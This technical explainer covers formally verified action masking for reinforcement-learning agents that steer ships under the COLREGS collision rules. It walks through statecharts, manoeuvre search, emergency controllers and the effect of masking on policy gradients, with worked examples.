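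A verified manoeuvre is safe only if the other vessel stays close to the predicted path. The enlarged hull gives some protection. For a 175 m ship, it adds 350 m in each dimension, or 175 m on each side if the addition is centred. Over 40 s, the length of the shortest manoeuvre, a vessel accelerating at the limit strays only 36 m from its nominal position. It would exceed the 175 m margin after about 88 s, and could be 900 m away after 200 s. Even a vessel that satisfies the stand-on rule R6 can leave the margin, because R6 allows course changes of up to 10°. At 6 m/s, a 10° change puts a ship about 210 m from its nominal position after 200 s. When a vessel leaves the margin, the ego vessel depends on the emergency test to detect the danger in time.

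An earlier method for cars was stricter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained an agent to choose between changing lanes and staying in lane on a motorway. Their program permits a choice only if the planned trajectory avoids the full set of positions predicted for each surrounding vehicle. They object to planners that rely on the most likely motion of other traffic, because collisions still happen when a vehicle deviates from it. The same objection applies to the ship's give-way manoeuvres, although there the assumed path comes from the law rather than a statistical estimate.

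### How far ahead to look

A longer horizon gives earlier warning, but the disc grows with the square of the time. The table shows how this affects the emergency test at the start of the running example. The calculation leaves out the speed limit and allows 180 m for the two hulls.

| Horizon | Radius of the disc | Distance between nominal positions | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 81 m | 2,319 m | about 2,060 m |
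| 120 s | 324 m | 1,810 m | about 1,310 m |
| 180 s | 729 m | 1,301 m | about 390 m |
| 240 s | 1,296 m | 792 m | none |

With a horizon of 240 s, the encounter would count as an emergency from the start, even if the speed limit is taken into account. The agent would lose all its ordinary actions and never get to choose a give-way turn. With a horizon of 60 s, it would keep those actions for much longer, but if both ships held their course, the encounter would count as an emergency only when they were about 770 m apart, little more than four ship lengths.

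Cars can use much shorter horizons because they can stop. In the motorway study, Krasowski and colleagues plan at most 2.7 s ahead and then append full braking to each trajectory. This braking, which the car never carries out, is used to check that the trajectory ends in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. If no trajectory passes, a cruise control that keeps a safe distance takes over. The COLREGS define no comparable safe state for a ship, as Krasowski and Althoff note, so a marine prediction cannot end after a few seconds in the same way.

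### Traffic rules that shrink the region

If the agent uses only physical limits to predict where other cars could go, it has almost no room to drive on a road. Koschi and Althoff assume that a car can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². The disc of positions the car could reach then has a radius of 4 m after one second and 36 m after three, so it soon covers the neighbouring lanes and much of the area beside them.

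They therefore use the traffic rules to make the sets smaller. Their program computes several sets for each vehicle, each from a different group of constraints, and keeps only the area where they overlap. If every set contains all acceptable behaviour, so does the overlap. Among other things, the constraints say that a vehicle

- stays on the road and out of lanes meant for oncoming traffic,
- drives no faster than 1.2 times the speed limit,
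- does not reverse,
- yields to traffic that has priority, and
- keeps a safe distance when it merges in front of the ego vehicle.

These constraints come mostly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Like the single path at sea, they make the guarantee depend on other people obeying the rules, but a law-abiding driver can still choose among many speeds and positions. Koschi and Althoff defend the restriction by arguing that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none.

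When a road user breaks a rule, the program stops assuming that this person will obey it. If a car brakes at 9 m/s², the program raises that car's assumed limit to 9.5 m/s². If a cyclist leaves the permitted road area, the program drops the constraint that kept the cyclist there. In CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool for this kind of prediction, removing an assumption enlarges that road user's predicted region and leaves the ego vehicle less space. The program makes this correction only after it detects a violation, so a driver who has obeyed every rule so far and suddenly swerves can still leave the predicted region. Koschi and Althoff therefore propose that the ego vehicle always have a fail-safe trajectory ready, and that it try to reduce the damage if a collision becomes inevitable.

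Koschi and Althoff tested the prediction on four drives along a 17 km route near Munich in March 2019, with a horizon of 3 s. The prediction ran live in the car, but they computed the matching trajectories afterwards because they did not have official approval to let the car follow them. Violations by motor vehicles were rare: 0.03% exceeded the acceleration limit and 0.21% exceeded 1.2 times the speed limit. Pedestrians exceeded their acceleration limit of 1 m/s² in 6.91% of cases, and the program had to drop the lane or road constraints for 31% of cyclists. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors and incomplete maps rather than to the road users' behaviour. These errors are still a concern for the system, because the predicted sets depend on the same measurements and maps.

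In a few situations they found no safe trajectory at all. In one, the map had no priority information, so the region that an oncoming car might occupy extended across the ego vehicle's lane. The map also had no lane for a cyclist riding alongside, so the program could predict the cyclist's movement only from physical limits. Without the missing rules, the predicted regions were too large to drive around.

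### Traffic out of sight

The agent must also allow for traffic that its sensors cannot see. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary road users at the edge of the visible area, give them every permitted starting speed, and predict the regions they could occupy, as for real road users. *Don't double it* (2026) describes how worst-case assumptions of this kind can make a car too cautious. Early methods assumed, for example, that an infinitely long vehicle might emerge from a hidden area at top speed. A car that plans for this drives too cautiously, can become stuck in dense traffic, and may even create danger because other drivers find it unpredictable. Newer learning-based methods divide the hidden area into a grid and estimate the probability that each cell is occupied. These methods can be less cautious, but they give up the mathematical guarantee that Althoff and Magdici introduced sets to provide.

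A planner can keep the sets and still be less cautious. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes a program that keeps track of past observations. If the car's sensors have just shown that a stretch of road was empty, a vehicle hidden there now must have entered since, which limits where it can be and how fast it can be moving. As the car advances, the program rules out more of these possibilities and has a smaller region to plan around.

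## How are the compliant actions found?

The program must determine which rule is in force before it can search for compliant actions, and the ships' current positions do not always provide enough information. Suppose another vessel is 10° off the ego vessel's starboard bow when a crossing begins, and the ego vessel turns 20° to starboard. The other vessel is now 10° off the port bow, so the predicate "crossing" is false, even if the ships are still on a collision course. A program that evaluated only the current positions would apply no rule and would stop restricting the agent's actions halfway through the manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff prevent this with a statechart that keeps the crossing rule in force from the start of the crossing until the collision course ends.

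### Six states

The statechart is in exactly one state at a time. Five of the states belong to normal operation, and the sixth is emergency operation.

| State | Begins when | Ends when | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The voyage starts, or an encounter is over | An encounter begins | All 49 ordinary actions |
| Stand-on | The ego vessel becomes the stand-on vessel | It is no longer the stand-on vessel | Only zero acceleration with zero turning |
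| Head-on | A head-on encounter is due to last at least 60 s | The collision course ends | Verified turns to starboard |
| Crossing | A crossing with the other vessel to starboard is due to last at least 60 s | The collision course ends | Verified turns to starboard |
| Overtaking | The ego vessel is overtaking, and the encounter is due to last at least 60 s | The collision course ends | Verified turns to one side |
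| Emergency | The emergency test succeeds, in any other state | The other vessel is behind, moving away and far enough off | Only the emergency action |

Every voyage starts in the no-conflict state because Krasowski and Althoff assume that no collision rule applies at the start. In the running example, the crossing begins as the ego vessel settles on its northerly course. The program predicts that the crossing will persist, so the statechart moves to the crossing state. It stays there until the ships are no longer on a collision course, unless an emergency begins first.

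The other transitions follow the rulebook's order of priority. The statechart can go directly from stand-on to a give-way state, but not from one give-way state to another.

In two of the six states, stand-on and emergency, the agent has nothing to decide. The stand-on restriction has no time limit and lasts until the ego vessel is no longer the stand-on vessel or the emergency test succeeds.

That test can succeed surprisingly early. If the roles in the running example are reversed, the agent controls the westbound ship and has to stand on. If neither ship changes course, the emergency again begins after about a minute, so the agent's ship would stop standing on before the other ship's 130 s deadline.

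### The fifty actions

In the no-conflict state, the agent may choose any ordinary action. Each one combines an acceleration with a turning rate:

- acceleration: −0.048, −0.032, −0.016, 0, 0.016, 0.032 or 0.048 m/s²
- turning rate: −0.018, −0.012, −0.006, 0, 0.006, 0.012 or 0.018 rad/s

Seven accelerations and seven turning rates make 49 combinations, and the emergency action brings the total to 50. The preprint of Krasowski and Althoff's article in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* and Krasowski's thesis both give the total as 49, including the emergency action. The preprint also lists the smallest turning rate as 0.06 rad/s. This must be a misprint for 0.006, because 0.06 is twice the ship's maximum of 0.03 rad/s and the listed rates would no longer be evenly spaced.

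The ship can accelerate at up to 0.24 m/s², five times the largest acceleration among these actions, but Krasowski and Althoff consider the narrower range more reasonable for ordinary sailing on the open sea. Only the emergency controller can use the full range.

Because the list of actions is finite, the program can test each relevant action while the ship is under way. Continuous controls would give it infinitely many to test. Planners based on numerical optimisation do handle continuous controls, but Krasowski and Althoff note that temporal logic rules often give these planners constraints that are hard to solve. A finite list does prevent the agent from choosing anything between its entries, such as a turn at 0.015 rad/s. For future work, Krasowski and Althoff suggest a continuous version in which the program would correct the agent's proposed action to a compliant one.

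### Building a manoeuvre out of turns

A give-way duty extends over as much as 200 s, so the program cannot judge a ten-second action by itself. It builds whole manoeuvres instead, and permits an action only if the action begins a manoeuvre that passes the checks. The building blocks are segments of 40 s, during which the acceleration and turning rate stay constant. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose the side. In a head-on encounter or a crossing, it is always starboard. The COLREGS leave the side open for overtaking, so Krasowski and Althoff add a rule of their own: turn to port if the other vessel's course points further right than the ego vessel's, and otherwise to starboard.
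2. List the candidate turns, which are the actions that change the course by at least 20° within one segment. At 0.006 rad/s the ship turns only about 14° in 40 s, so the candidates use 0.012 or 0.018 rad/s.
3. Simulate one candidate for 40 s and check the result. If it passes, the search for this candidate is over.
4. If it fails, extend it by another segment. The ship either continues the same turn or straightens out, and if it straightens out, it either holds its speed or accelerates.
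5. Check all the extended manoeuvres. Stop if at least one passes, and otherwise extend them again.
6. Give up on the candidate after five segments, or 200 s, the time that R3 allows for ending the risk of collision. The search then returns an empty set for it.

The program does this for each candidate in turn. The permitted actions are the candidates for which it found at least one successful manoeuvre.

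As before, a manoeuvre passes if the ego vessel stays clear of the other vessel's enlarged hull throughout and is off the collision course at the end. Both conditions are needed. Two ships can stay apart for 40 s while heading for a collision four minutes later, so the program has to check for collisions beyond the end of the manoeuvre. The hull check is needed because an ego vessel that sailed right through the other ship in simulation would be moving away from it at the end, and so would no longer be on a collision course.

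### What the pruning saves

If unrestricted, each of the five segments could use any of the 49 ordinary actions, which gives 49⁵, or about 282 million, manoeuvres. The search reduces this number by limiting the choices for each segment. The first segment has to be a candidate turn, and later segments can only continue that turn or straighten out. Once the ship has straightened out, it has to repeat the same action until the end, so it cannot turn again or change its acceleration.

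Suppose the ship can straighten out in four ways, either at constant speed or with one of the three positive accelerations from the list. Each candidate then gives one manoeuvre after the first segment and five after the second, because the ship can keep turning or straighten out in any of the four ways. Only the manoeuvre that is still turning can branch again, so each further segment adds four. After five segments, one candidate gives 17 manoeuvres and two candidates give 34.

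Krasowski and Althoff give the running time of the search as

O(n · N_c · N_acc)

where n is the number of segments, N_c the number of candidate turns and N_acc the number of ways to straighten out. This means that the work grows at most in proportion to the product of the three. The formula matches the number of manoeuvres at the deepest level. Since the search also checks every shorter level on the way, the total grows with n² rather than n: 45 manoeuvres per candidate in this example, not 17. With a limit of five segments the difference hardly matters, and either figure is tiny compared with 282 million.

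The pruning also removes manoeuvres that satisfy the rules. R3 gives a ship 130 s to complete its turn, so the ship could wait before turning, or turn at 0.006 rad/s for a minute and reach about 21°, but the search includes neither option. The law discourages most of the excluded manoeuvres anyway, since Rule 16 calls for early and substantial action. Leaving out braking after a turn is more debatable, because slowing down can help a ship pass behind another.

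Once the agent has picked a candidate, the ship carries out the turn for the full 40 s, or four simulator time steps, unless an emergency interrupts it. If the ship is then no longer on a collision course, the statechart returns to the no-conflict state and the agent can again choose any ordinary action. Otherwise, the agent can choose only verified continuations of the manoeuvre it has begun. Without this restriction, it could join the first half of one verified manoeuvre to the second half of another, a combination the program would never have checked.

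### Two turns in the running example

The ego vessel is heading north at 6 m/s, and the other vessel is 2,000 m north and 2,000 m east of it, heading west at the same speed. The following calculation assumes constant speed during the candidate turns. Krasowski and Althoff's example search trees also start from two candidates, which would be the two sharper turning rates.

In 40 s at 0.018 rad/s, the ego vessel turns by 0.018 × 40 = 0.72 rad, or about 41°. It follows a circle with a radius of 6 / 0.018 ≈ 333 m and ends up about 83 m east and 220 m north of where it started. The other vessel moves 240 m west in the same time, which leaves it 1,677 m east and 1,780 m north of the ego vessel.

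The ego vessel now moves east at 3.956 m/s and north at 4.511 m/s. Subtracting the other vessel's velocity gives a relative velocity of 9.956 m/s east and 4.511 m/s north. If both ships hold their new courses, the smallest distance between their centres will be

|1,677 × 4.511 − 1,780 × 9.956| / √(9.956² + 4.511²) ≈ 929 m

The ego vessel passes behind the other ship about 207 s after the end of the turn.

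The collision test covers a range of speeds, so the program has to repeat the calculation for speeds between 5 and 7 m/s. The table gives the smallest distance for the sharper turn, for the gentler turn at 0.012 rad/s, and for two ways of extending the gentler turn.

| Manoeuvre | Total change of course | At 5 m/s | At 6 m/s | At 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 rad/s for 40 s | 41° | 1,022 m | 929 m | 850 m |
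| 0.012 rad/s for 40 s | 27.5° | 759 m | 629 m | 517 m |
| 0.012 rad/s for 40 s, then straight for 40 s | 27.5° | 736 m | 629 m | 537 m |
| 0.012 rad/s for 80 s | 55° | 1,173 m | 1,124 m | 1,082 m |

How large a distance must be depends on the radius of the collision cone. The 525 m used so far covers only the other vessel. Krasowski and Althoff (2021) add the ego vessel's own radius. If that radius is one ship length (175 m), the full radius is 700 m.

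The sharper turn clears both radii, 525 m and 700 m, at every tested speed, so the search accepts it after one segment. The gentler turn falls 8 m short of the 525 m radius at 7 m/s, and with the 700 m radius it also fails at 6 m/s. If a single speed inside the cone is enough to count as a collision course, the gentler turn therefore needs a second segment. But the printed formula could also mean that all the speeds must be inside. In that case, the search would accept the gentler turn after one segment with either radius, because the ships miss by 759 m at 5 m/s.

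In the second segment, continuing the turn leaves more than enough room. Straightening out at constant speed passes the check with a radius of 525 m, but by only 12 m, and fails with 700 m. Accelerating brings the ships closer together. Even at the smallest positive acceleration, 0.016 m/s², the ego vessel would reach 6.64 m/s by the end of the second segment, and at the top of the tested speed range the ships would come within about 480 m of each other. Braking would have increased the distance.

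This case also exposes a gap in the search pseudocode. As soon as one manoeuvre passes, the pseudocode returns all manoeuvres of the same length, including those that failed. Here, the agent could choose the accelerating continuation as well as the ones that passed. Krasowski and Althoff describe the output as the verified part of the search tree, so they evidently intend to remove the failures, but anyone implementing the pseudocode has to add that step.

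The mask therefore leaves the agent the sharper turn and the gentler one. They are not equally good, because the emergency test still runs during the manoeuvre and uses the full region that the other vessel could reach. At the end of the gentler turn's first segment, the nominal positions 180 s ahead are about 820 m apart, while the predicted region and the two hulls together extend about 910 m, so the ship would be in an emergency before the second segment began. With the sharper turn, the smallest such distance is about 913 m, 30 s into the turn. The ship then avoids an emergency by a few metres, but that margin is too small for an estimate of this kind to be certain.

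So the search can approve a manoeuvre that the ship will never complete. The agent loses 0.5 points for each time step under emergency control, which gives it an incentive to learn to prefer the sharper turn.

### Three kinds of emergency manoeuvre

In an emergency, the program stops searching for compliant actions and the emergency controller steers the ship. The COLREGS do not define minimising the risk of collision, so Krasowski and Althoff conclude that they cannot formally specify or verify an emergency manoeuvre. The predicate for an emergency manoeuvre in R1 therefore stands for whatever the controller does.

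The controller has three modes, and it selects one when the emergency begins.

In **base mode**, the controller steers for a point behind the other vessel and updates that point as the vessel moves. This is usually the safest place to go, because a ship moving forward leaves the water behind it free. In the running example, the gentler turn would lead to this mode, and the ego vessel would probably turn further to starboard.

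**Ahead mode** is for when the other vessel is coming towards the ego vessel. The point behind the other vessel's stern is then on the far side of that vessel, so steering for it would bring the two closer to a head-on collision. The controller uses ahead mode if the other vessel is within 45° of the ego vessel's bow and its course is within 45° of the opposite of the ego vessel's course. The ego vessel then turns by 90°, to a side that depends on the other vessel's position and course. If this has not resolved the emergency by the time the ego vessel is 525 m from where it started the manoeuvre, the controller changes to base mode.

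The controller uses **stern mode** when another vessel is almost directly behind and still fairly far away. Accelerating briefly is enough in this case, and turning round to get behind the other vessel would be a long detour. The ego vessel accelerates at 0.048 m/s² for 60 s and then holds its speed, which puts it about 430 m further ahead after 180 s than it would otherwise be. Before choosing this mode, the controller repeats the emergency test with the acceleration included. Stern mode is the only one of the three modes for which the program checks the planned path against the full predicted region.

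In base and ahead modes, a tracking controller turns the chosen point into steering commands. It is a Lyapunov controller, which means that its designers define a measure of error that is zero at the goal and then derive commands that make the error shrink. If δ is the angle between the ship's heading and the direction of the point, the error in heading is

V = 1 − cos² δ = sin² δ

With the published settings, the command for the turning rate simplifies to ω = 2 tan δ. This exceeds the ship's limit of 0.03 rad/s once δ is larger than about 0.9°, so the ship turns as hard as it can until it points almost exactly at the target. While δ is more than about 33°, it turns without accelerating. If the target is behind the ship, the formula would turn the ship the wrong way, because the tangent is negative between 90° and 180°. The ship therefore cannot always steer directly for the target, so the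 program first picks an intermediate point that the ship can reach from its current state and steers for that.

An emergency ends when the other vessel is behind the ego vessel, moving away, and more than two ship lengths (350 m) from it. Both the preprint and the thesis contain mistakes in two of these tests. The distance test requires a distance of at most 350 m, although according to the accompanying text it must be larger. The test for "behind" uses the sector from 270° to 90°, which is the half in front of the ship under the convention used for the other predicates. The sector for stern mode has the same problem.

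Even with these slips corrected, the remaining test oddly counts the other vessel as moving away only if the two courses differ by at least 90°. If the ego vessel uses stern mode to pull ahead of a ship following on the same course, the gap may keep growing, but the courses remain parallel, so by this definition the emergency never ends.

Base mode may also conflict with what a law-abiding ship does. In the reversed example, the agent controls the westbound ship and has to stand on. After about a minute, the emergency test succeeds and the controller steers to port, aiming behind the northbound ship. The northbound ship may only then be turning to starboard to pass behind the agent's ship, in which case the two ships turn towards each other. Krasowski and Althoff's simulated encounters would not show this, because the other vessel in them keeps an almost constant course and speed whatever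 the ego vessel does.

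## How does masking change learning?

In the running example, the search leaves the agent two permitted actions, a sharper and a gentler turn to starboard. The policy network still produces a score for every action, because its number of outputs is fixed. The mask acts on these scores before the agent draws an action at random, so it affects both what the ship does and what the network learns.

### From scores to probabilities

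The network's raw scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If l_a is the logit of action a in state s, then

π(a | s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The masked version multiplies each term by the check φ, which is 1 for a verified action and 0 for any other:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) exp(l_a) / Σ_b φ(s, b) exp(l_b)

Suppose the ship has only four actions, and an early policy prefers to hold its course. The mask permits the two starboard turns.

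| Action | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 2 | 7.39 | 58% | 0% |
| Turn to port | 0 | 1.00 | 8% | 0% |
| Turn to starboard at 0.018 rad/s | 1 | 2.72 | 21% | 62% |
| Turn to starboard at 0.012 rad/s | 0.5 | 1.65 | 13% | 38% |

The sharper turn is about 1.65 times as likely as the gentler one in both columns, because the mask removes the forbidden actions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest.

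In practice, programmers replace each forbidden logit with a very large negative number, such as −100 million, and then apply the ordinary softmax. But if the mask forbids every action, all the logits become equal and the softmax gives every forbidden action the same positive probability, so the program has to check for this case separately.

### The gradient of a forbidden action

Krasowski and Althoff train their agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. Such methods adjust the logits after each action according to the return G, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. In the basic version, the change is proportional to G × (1 − π(a)) for the chosen action a and to −G × π(b) for every other action b, so a positive return makes the chosen action more likely.

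If the agent takes the sharper turn and receives a return of 1, the nudges without a mask are +0.79 for the sharper turn, −0.58 for holding course, −0.13 for the gentler turn and −0.08 for the turn to port. With the mask, they are +0.38 for the sharper turn, −0.38 for the gentler turn, and exactly zero for the two forbidden actions, holding course and turning to port.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that masking yields a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, provided the update uses the masked probabilities. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem still applies. Huang and Ontañón also tried a naive version that samples actions with the mask but computes the gradient without it. On their largest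 test map, it needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

When the mask permits only one action, that action has probability 1 and its nudge is zero as well. This happens whenever the ship agent stands on or is in an emergency, so the policy learns nothing directly from its actions there. It can still learn from the rewards at those steps, because they count towards the return of earlier actions. For example, the penalty for steps under emergency control lowers the return of the gentler turn.

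Because the gradient is zero, the network also never learns that a forbidden action is bad. The action's logit may still drift, because all the logits depend on shared weights, but no experience with that action corrects it. Huang and Ontañón measured the effect in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which the agent had to harvest resources. They trained agents with a mask that let them select only valid units, then removed the mask. The average score fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the agents selected a location without a valid unit about 150 times per game of at most 200 steps. A ship agent trained with a mask should likewise not be expected to follow the COLREGS without it.

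The same experiments show why masking can beat penalties. The largest map has 576 locations, and usually only two contain units that the agent can usefully select, so a random selection is valid about 0.35% of the time. Masked agents scored 40 on every map. Agents penalized for invalid actions matched this only on the smallest map, and only with the smallest penalty. On the three larger maps, none had an average score above 1.

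Masking probably helps less with ships than in the game. If two of the 49 ordinary actions are verified, a random choice will be one of them about 4% of the time. Also, a forbidden turn still moves the ship, possibly towards its goal, whereas an invalid action in the game does nothing.

### Masking learned values

Some algorithms have no separate policy to mask. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s, and usually picks the action with the highest value. Krasowski and colleagues describe how to restrict it. When the agent explores, it draws at random from the permitted actions, and otherwise it takes the best permitted one. The learning target needs the same restriction:

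target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions permitted in the next state s′)

Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the next state's action values are 40 for holding course, 30 for the sharper turn and 25 for the gentler one. If the mask forbids holding course in that state, the correct target is 0.99 × 30 = 29.7. An algorithm that ignored the mask would use 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, which is based on an action the agent cannot take. Because the agent would never try that action there, it would have no direct experience to correct the estimate of 40.

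### Replacing or projecting an unsafe action

Methods that correct the agent's proposed actions use either action replacement or action projection. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either drawn at random from the safe set or produced by a fail-safe controller. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.

The choice of method changes what the agent experiences, even when the safe actions are the same. Without a restriction, the policy in the example proposes a forbidden action 66% of the time. Random replacement splits this 66% equally between the two starboard turns. Projection assigns all of it to the gentler turn, whose rate of 0.012 rad/s is the closest permitted rate to both holding course and turning to port.

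| Action carried out | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard at 0.018 rad/s | 62% | 54% | 21% |
| Turn to starboard at 0.012 rad/s | 38% | 46% | 79% |

Projection does badly here because the gentler turn leads to an emergency. More generally, projection concentrates the agent's experience on the boundary of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found in experiments that boundary actions often left a much smaller safe set at the next step.

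When replacement or projection changes an action, the agent can learn from either the action it proposed or the one that was executed. Suppose the agent proposes to hold its course and the ship turns to starboard instead. The algorithm can record the proposal together with the reward for the turn. The recorded action then comes from the agent's policy, but the agent gets no signal that its action was changed, and it learns to associate holding course with the results of turning. Adding a penalty for each intervention provides that signal. Alternatively, the algorithm can record the turn, which is what the ship actually did, but this causes problems for methods such as PPO, which assume that recorded actions came from the current policy. Masking a finite list of actions avoids this choice because the agent's chosen action is the one executed. However, the agent gets no signal about which actions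 the mask removed, and Krasowski and colleagues leave open whether it would learn better with one.

Masking, replacement and projection also differ in how much computation they need. Masking must check every action that might be permitted, so the work grows in proportion to the number of those actions. Replacement can work with just a check of the proposed action and one safe fallback. This would save little in the ship example, where the search starts from only two candidate turns. Projection must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is fast if the problem has a simple form, such as a quadratic objective with linear constraints. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors sometimes left the problem without a solution, and they recommend projection mainly for people who already have a suitable formulation.

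### A benchmark from 2023

The same researchers compared the methods on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under bounded random disturbances. They trained each configuration ten times, using DQN, two versions of PPO, and two algorithms designed for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. All the methods shared one precomputed set of safe states, so differences in the results come from how each method intervened.

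The table gives mean rewards for the trained quadrotor agents under three of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better. The agents learned from their own proposals, without a penalty for interventions.

| Algorithm | No restriction | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
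| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

Every restricted agent stayed safe. The unrestricted agents with TD3 and continuous PPO had violation rates of about 0.95. The unrestricted agent with discrete PPO had no violations in these tests and earned the highest reward in its row. Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms, and adding a penalty for interventions generally improved the results.

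This ranking is weak evidence about ships. No method ranks first in all three rows, and with discrete PPO the standard deviations for masking and replacement were 0.14 and 0.16, larger than the difference between their means. The tasks also involve no other traffic and no rules with deadlines. Krasowski and colleagues cite two earlier driving comparisons with opposite results. Brosowsky and colleagues found in 2021 that masking converged slightly faster than projection for adaptive cruise control. Wang found in 2022 that a masked agent reached its goal less often than one with projection, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions.

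### Masks for continuous actions

The continuous mask in this benchmark was deliberately simple. It treats both the full action set A and the permitted set A_φ as boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each control, and rescales the proposal from one to the other:

new action = min A_φ + (proposal − min A) × (width of A_φ) / (width of A)

Suppose the full range of turning rates is −0.018 to 0.018 rad/s and the permitted range is −0.006 to 0.006 rad/s. A proposal of 0.009 is halfway between zero and the upper limit of the full range, so it is rescaled to 0.003, halfway between zero and the permitted upper limit. The agent learns from the proposal rather than the rescaled action, because the policy assigned its probabilities to proposals.

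Krasowski and colleagues require both boxes to have the same centre, which excludes the crossing rule. To turn by 20° within 40 s, the ship needs a rate of at least 0.0087 rad/s. If starboard is positive, the permitted rates lie between 0.0087 and 0.018 rad/s, so their centre is about 0.0134, not zero. The formula could still map the full range onto this one, but a proposal of zero would then mean a turn at about 0.0134 rad/s during a crossing and a steady course at other times.

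A box can also fit the safe actions poorly. In the running example, the safe accelerations depend on how sharply the ship turns. A box containing only safe combinations would have to leave out some gentler turns or some accelerations, even where they are safe in other combinations.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends continuous masks from boxes to more expressive sets and demonstrates them in four benchmark environments. Its masks keep "relevant" actions, a broader category than safe ones. The relevant set comes from a safety requirement in some experiments and from a limit on the power supply in others. A continuous mask guarantees safety only if a verification method produced the set.

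If the permitted set isn't a box, a program can choose a point inside it and move each proposal towards that point in a straight line. This works if the set is convex, meaning that the line between any two of its points stays inside it. The overtaking rule R5 permits turns to either side but not a steady course, so its permitted turning rates form two separate ranges, which together are not convex. The program would have to choose a side first, as Krasowski and Althoff's search does.

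Verification is the harder requirement. At each step, the program must explicitly describe a whole region of actions and prove that every action in it is safe, rather than check actions one by one. In the 2023 benchmark, converting the safe set into a usable form already took too much computation for systems with many state variables. At sea, the proof would also have to cover manoeuvres of up to 200 s for every turning rate in the range.

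### What the agent cannot observe

Rules about time create another difficulty, which also affects finite lists. The ship's mask depends on the statechart's current state and, during a manoeuvre, on the search-tree branch the ship is following. Krasowski and Althoff list 27 observations: four about the ego vessel's motion, six about the goal, twelve about surrounding traffic and five about whether the voyage has ended. None gives the statechart's state or the branch. They do not discuss this omission, but its effects follow from how the method works.

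Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the current observation and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, but that assumption fails here. Suppose the agent chooses a turn at 0.018 rad/s. The turn lasts one step of 10 s and changes the course by about 10° in the no-conflict state, but it lasts 40 s and changes the course by about 41° in the crossing state. If the observations are otherwise the same, the network cannot distinguish the two states, even though the same action has different results in each.

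This makes the learning problem partially observable. PPO judges an action by comparing its return with a learned estimate of what the situation is worth. If a situation is worth 30 points when no rule applies and 20 when the ship is committed to a manoeuvre, and both occur equally often, the estimate settles near 25. When no rule applies, actions then look about 5 points better than they are, and during the manoeuvre they look about 5 points worse, which adds noise to training.

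The mask reduces this problem. If two hidden situations permit entirely different actions, the network can store its preferences for each in separate logits, and the mask selects the relevant ones. The problem remains for actions that both situations permit, and for the estimate of the situation's value.

The other vessel's course is missing from the observations as well. The agent receives only the distance and direction to that vessel and the rate at which the distance changes. In the running example, these are 2,828 m, 45° to starboard and a closing speed of 8.5 m/s. If the other vessel were heading south at 6 m/s instead of west, all three values would be the same, but the ships would pass 2,000 m apart, and the mask would permit all 49 ordinary actions instead of two turns. The direction to the vessel stays constant only on the collision course, so it would distinguish the two cases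 within a few steps. However, Krasowski and Althoff's two-layer network has no memory of earlier observations.

Adding the missing information would be easy. Six extra inputs, one for each state of the statechart, would indicate which rule is in force. A few more could give the branch of the search tree and the other vessel's velocity. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often add safety-relevant quantities to the state in this way. The mask itself could also be an input, but it shows only what is permitted now, while the statechart's state also indicates which restrictions will follow. Training agents with and without these inputs would show how much the omission impairs learning. It can't prevent learning altogether, because the published agent learns to reach its goal in most voyages.

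None of this affects compliance, because the program that computes the mask has the statechart's state and the other vessel's exact velocity.

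## What exactly is proved, and under which assumptions?

Krasowski and Althoff build their guarantee by proving that the different kinds of encounter exclude one another (Lemma 1), that the statechart follows the rulebook (Theorem 1), and that the ship sails a compliant course if its agent chooses only permitted actions (Theorem 2).

### Can two encounter rules apply at once?

Lemma 1 is the claim that, for any two vessels, at most one of the predicates head_on, crossing, overtake and keep is true at a time. The predicate keep is true when the ego vessel must stand on. The proof examines each of the six pairs of predicates in turn.

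The area around the ego vessel is divided into front, right, left and stern sectors, and the other vessel can be in only one at a time. A head-on encounter requires it to be in the front sector, a crossing in the right sector, and keep in the left or stern sector, so no two of these three situations can occur together.

The three pairs that involve overtake need more care, because overtake requires the ego vessel to be in the other vessel's stern sector. Head-on and overtake exclude each other, because a ship that meets another bow to bow is not behind it. Crossing and overtake can both hold under the paper's printed definitions, although Krasowski and Althoff argue that this is geometrically impossible.

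Suppose the ego vessel heads north at 7.6 m/s. Another vessel, sailing at 3 m/s, is 2,200 m away and 20° to starboard, on a course 40° to the left of north. The two will collide in about 390 s. The other vessel is in the right sector and heading left, so crossing is true. Seen from the other vessel, the ego vessel is 60° from dead astern, which is within the stern sector of 67.5° on either side. The ego vessel is also faster, and the courses differ by less than 67.5°, so overtake is true as well.

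This overlap is harmless because both rules require the ego vessel to give way, and in both cases the search for manoeuvres turns it to starboard.

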